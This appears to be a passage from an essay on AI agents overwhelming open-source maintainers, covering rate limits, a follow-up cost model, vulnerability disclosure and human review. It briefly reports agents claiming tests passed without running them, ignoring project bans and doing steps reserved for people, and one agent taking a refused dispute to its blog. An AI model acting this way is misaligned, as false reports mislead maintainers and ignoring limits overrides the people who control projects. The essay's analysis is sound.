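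Maintainers may still care whether a person is behind the conduct. In *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, a mailing-list thread from July 2026, Even Rouault explains why MapServer, a program for publishing maps online, now caps these users at three open pull requests. Agents had been sending pull requests that Rouault was unwilling to review. In a reply, geographika (2026) quotes two further messages. In one, a colleague agrees to three, saying "your guess is as good as mine." In the other, Rouault discusses three pull requests from an account whose profile described it as an agent on its first task. The account was within the cap, but Rouault wanted all three closed because no person was behind them.

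The same limit can also restrict people and agents differently. If a project allowed nine reminders, few people would send that many, but an agent that continues until something stops it would send all nine.

### Count an operator's agents together

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) describe "vexatious litigants", who already overwhelm courts with meritless claims, each of which they are entitled to file. They also collected 84 cases of recent surges in requests to government services that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. They argue that if an agency verified people's identity, it could automatically enforce a limit for each claimant. That limit would hold however many agents the claimant used.

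*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar principle for websites. An agent that proves whom it represents would have the same access as that person, and anonymous agents would have free but limited access. In open source, the limit would then apply to whoever decides to make the requests, so an operator with forty agents would have to choose which requests matter most, as a person does.

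Open source has no such identity checks, and many contributors use pseudonyms. Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove somebody has authorised it without naming that person. A project would also need to know that the same person had authorised all of an operator's agents to count them together. GitHub's cap can't do this across projects, though Moraes and Wolf say the company is exploring ways to catch people who open pull requests in hundreds of repositories at once.

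Giving each operator a single allowance can be unfair to large ones. If 500 engineers at one company each ran into a different bug, they would have to share a limit designed for one person. A pace agreed with the maintainers would suit them better. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain before it sends large numbers of findings to one project.

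Limits counted per operator address the problem most directly, because the load on a few volunteers depends on how much one operator demands from them. Until projects can identify operators, the best substitute is to set the same limits on conduct for people and agents. Limits that apply only to agents are harder to justify, except where nobody reads the replies. But even under equal limits, an agent needs an explicit rule for when to stop.

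### When another follow-up is worth sending

Suppose a useful reply is worth 100 minutes to the sender. The first follow-up has a 20% chance of getting one, and each later follow-up has half the chance of the one before. The first is therefore worth 20 minutes on average, the second 10, the third 5 and so on. The maintainer takes 5 minutes to read each one. Every sender follows the same rule and sends another follow-up only if it is worth more than the time it takes.

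A person who spends 8 minutes on each follow-up, and counts only their own time, sends two. An agent that spends three seconds on each sends nine. The ninth has less than a 0.1% chance of success, but it is worth about five seconds, which is more than the three it takes to send. If the agent also counts the maintainer's 5 minutes per follow-up, it sends two, like the person.

The person's own effort stops them early, even if they never think about the maintainer. The agent stops early only if somebody has told it to count the maintainer's time. If it doesn't and the first two follow-ups fail, the other seven have a combined chance of success of about 10%, and reading them takes the maintainer about 33 minutes on average.

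People's restraint isn't exactly right either. If both sides' time counts, a person's follow-up takes 13 minutes, so only the first is worthwhile. An agent's takes 5.05 minutes, so a second is worthwhile too. The difference in time alone is therefore no reason for an agent to send fewer follow-ups than a person, but the agent has to work out when to stop, while effort holds a person back.

Even an agent that accounts for the maintainer's time can waste it if it doesn't know about other agents. Suppose ten agents each send a first follow-up about the same matter, and each correctly judges that an expected gain of 20 minutes justifies 5 minutes of reading. If the maintainer's answer doesn't depend on how many agents raise the matter, ten messages together have the same 20% chance of success as one. The maintainer then spends 50 minutes reading for an expected gain of 20 minutes.

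Higher stakes justify more persistence. The table shows how many follow-ups each sender would send if a reply were worth more or less than in the original example.

| Value of a reply | Person counting their own 8 minutes | Agent counting only its own 0.05 minutes | Agent also counting the maintainer's 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 10,000 minutes | 8 | 16 | 9 |

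Ten thousand minutes is about 167 hours, which could easily be too low for a security hole in a widely used library. A fixed limit of two follow-ups would suit the ordinary case but stop this sender seven too early.

The sender has to estimate the stakes, and can get them wrong. An agent that mistakenly values fixing a misaligned button at 10,000 minutes sends nine follow-ups, even though it counts the maintainer's time. The sender also has to guess the chance of success. Halving that chance with each message makes sense if the maintainer has probably read the earlier ones, but if they have been on holiday, the third message may have a better chance than the first.

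### What strict limits would lose

A limit produces a false positive when it blocks a follow-up that was worth sending. The most harmful example would be a serious vulnerability that an agent stops pursuing after one message goes unanswered. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629.

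That leaves 1,452 reports, or 29%, unacknowledged. Some may have been recent, and maintainers can fix a bug without replying. Some findings were probably wrong, although outside security firms confirmed 94% of those they checked. If Anthropic gave up on all the unacknowledged reports, some of the real vulnerabilities in them would probably stay unfixed.

People who report security flaws have a norm against giving up that quickly. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying*, guidance from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, advises them to give the other side the benefit of the doubt and keep trying. The centre considers a vendor non-responsive only after repeated attempts to reach it and at least two weeks of silence. The agreed publication date must also have passed or, if no date was agreed, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last response.

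The guidance gives an example from 2015. Ammar Askar had reported a flaw in the game Minecraft to its developer, Mojang, and twice asked for news without getting an answer. He concluded that Mojang hadn't tried to fix the flaw, and he published the details. But Mojang had tried a fix and hadn't tested it against Askar's demonstration, which still crashed the server. Askar later thought he should have given a final warning. A third message might have revealed the failed fix before attackers could read about the flaw.

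A wrong refusal is harder to notice if nobody contests it, but inviting everyone to contest refusals takes a lot of the maintainers' time when objecting is effortless. Suppose a project refuses 100 requests, 10 of them by mistake. Correcting a mistake is worth 100 minutes, and considering an objection takes 10. If people contest 8 of the mistaken refusals and 10 of the correct ones, the maintainers spend 180 minutes for a gain of up to 800. If agents contest all 100, the maintainers spend 1,000 minutes for a gain of at most 1,000.

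Something similar may be happening in German social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Schmitz and colleagues write that people now contest refusals more often because doing so has become easy, with no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. But unless those chances fell, more people also got mistaken decisions reversed.

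Other false positives affect people whom maintainers mistake for agents. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 AI detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged practically none of them as AI-generated, one flagged them all, and five others flagged more than 85%. After professional editors improved the English, some detectors flagged more of the manuscripts and others fewer. Whether maintainers suspect someone could therefore depend mostly on which detector they use.

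*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of non-native speakers' texts. It adds that the people accused often have the least standing to object. The error rate in open source could be quite different, because bug comments are much shorter than essays or manuscripts and many maintainers judge them by eye.

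Honesty doesn't reliably protect people either, because they often can't tell what they should disclose. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) finds that 51% of the AI policies it covers require disclosure and 74% require human involvement. But the policies often use vague words, such as "significant" or "meaningful", to define how much AI use counts. Somebody who used AI to translate a reminder might disclose it to be safe and then face the limits meant for unattended agents.

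Strict limits on agents would also hurt some people more than others. In *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers* (2025), ten visually impaired developers tried an AI assistant, which gave them more control and support but also created new accessibility problems. Schmitz and colleagues note that agents can handle the follow-up calls and repeated rejections that wear people down when they deal with government. They also warn that fees and similar obstacles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A project that blocks such help goes back to favouring people who have the time and confidence to keep asking in good English.

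### Where to set the threshold

Requiring new information in every follow-up would stop most of the nine reminders in the example, and a project could apply the rule to everyone. The rule also suits agents, which followed rules much more readily when those rules asked for an extra step. But an agent can always write a new analysis in seconds, and the maintainer has to read it to find out that it adds nothing. Some agents in Yang and colleagues' study even wrote that all tests passed without having run them.

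The new information should therefore be quick to check, such as a failing test. The rule should also allow one plain reminder after silence, in case the first message was lost.

If agents treated an explicit refusal as final in the channel where it was given, a maintainer would never have to refuse twice there, so repetition couldn't exhaust them. Silence and "not now" wouldn't count as refusals. ezyang advises maintainers to close unwanted pull requests with a brief explanation. The explanation takes a moment to write and lets the sender see whether the maintainer has misunderstood.

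One objection is that the rule makes mistakes final too. It may also push an agent into another channel, as when the agent in the matplotlib dispute turned to its blog. A project also can't count on agents to obey, since most agents in Yang and colleagues' tests kept their work after somebody quoted the ban to them. The researchers recommend controls outside the agent, such as a bot that closes its pull requests. A maintainer could also lock the thread to prevent follow-ups.

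Letting senders appeal a refusal once, in a message to one named person, would give people a way to correct mistaken refusals without reopening every thread. The appeal would have to identify a mistake that the named person can check. A similar route already exists for security reports that get no answer. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the finding to an outside coordinator, and CERT/CC lists a coordinator among the options for reporters.

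Somebody has to read the appeals, though, and many projects have only one maintainer. An agent that loses nothing by appealing may appeal every refusal, as in the example with 100 refusals. The project could stop accepting appeals from operators whose appeals keep failing, but those operators could come back under new names.

An outside route can also put pressure on a maintainer. For critical and high-severity vulnerabilities reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days even if there is no patch, down from 90 days under its earlier policy. It may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. The deadline makes a report harder to ignore, but users have a claim to know about a flaw that endangers them. An operator who wants a new menu option has no comparable reason to set a deadline.

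A shared count across agents would prevent the waste in the example of ten agents and one matter. An operator can arrange this alone by having its agents check a common log before they write. Agents of different operators would have to search for earlier messages about the same matter, which they can do in a public issue tracker but not on a private security list. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reviewed project policies and regulatory frameworks and found that none had a mechanism to protect reviewers, such as a rate limit or a waiting period.

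The main weakness of a shared count, as of GitHub's cap, is that people can get around it by opening new accounts. A project can give new accounts a smaller allowance until maintainers have accepted some of their work, but this also restricts honest newcomers. The count must also allow for separate users who hit the same crash.

Handing the matter over to an accountable person would restore some of the effort that agents removed. That person would have to decide that the request is still worth pursuing, and the maintainer would have someone to reason with. Maintainers appear to want this. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, maintainers named accountability as a problem in seven of the nine documents they wrote, and didn't name volume or infrastructure in any of them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* reports that DSPy, a framework for building software on language models, already tells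 agents not to open pull requests and to have their users submit the work instead. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, a security engineer reviews each vulnerability report from an automated system before the company sends it.

Anthropic's dashboard shows how much human review can slow an agent down. Its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the rate of reports and says many confirmed bugs are still unreported. Review therefore protects maintainers partly by delaying information they would want. The delay also gives operators a reason to skip review. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

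Undisclosed AI use is the hardest problem for this threshold. An operator who hides the agent can pose as the accountable person, and a maintainer can't see whether somebody thought about a message or only clicked "approve". Agents also don't reliably hand over to a person on their own. Yang and colleagues included some projects that reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request. In nine or ten attempts per model, every agent did that step itself.

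The operator's software would therefore have to wait for a person to read the thread and write the next follow-up before sending it. This would take someone who still cares about the bug about as long as a reminder did before agents.
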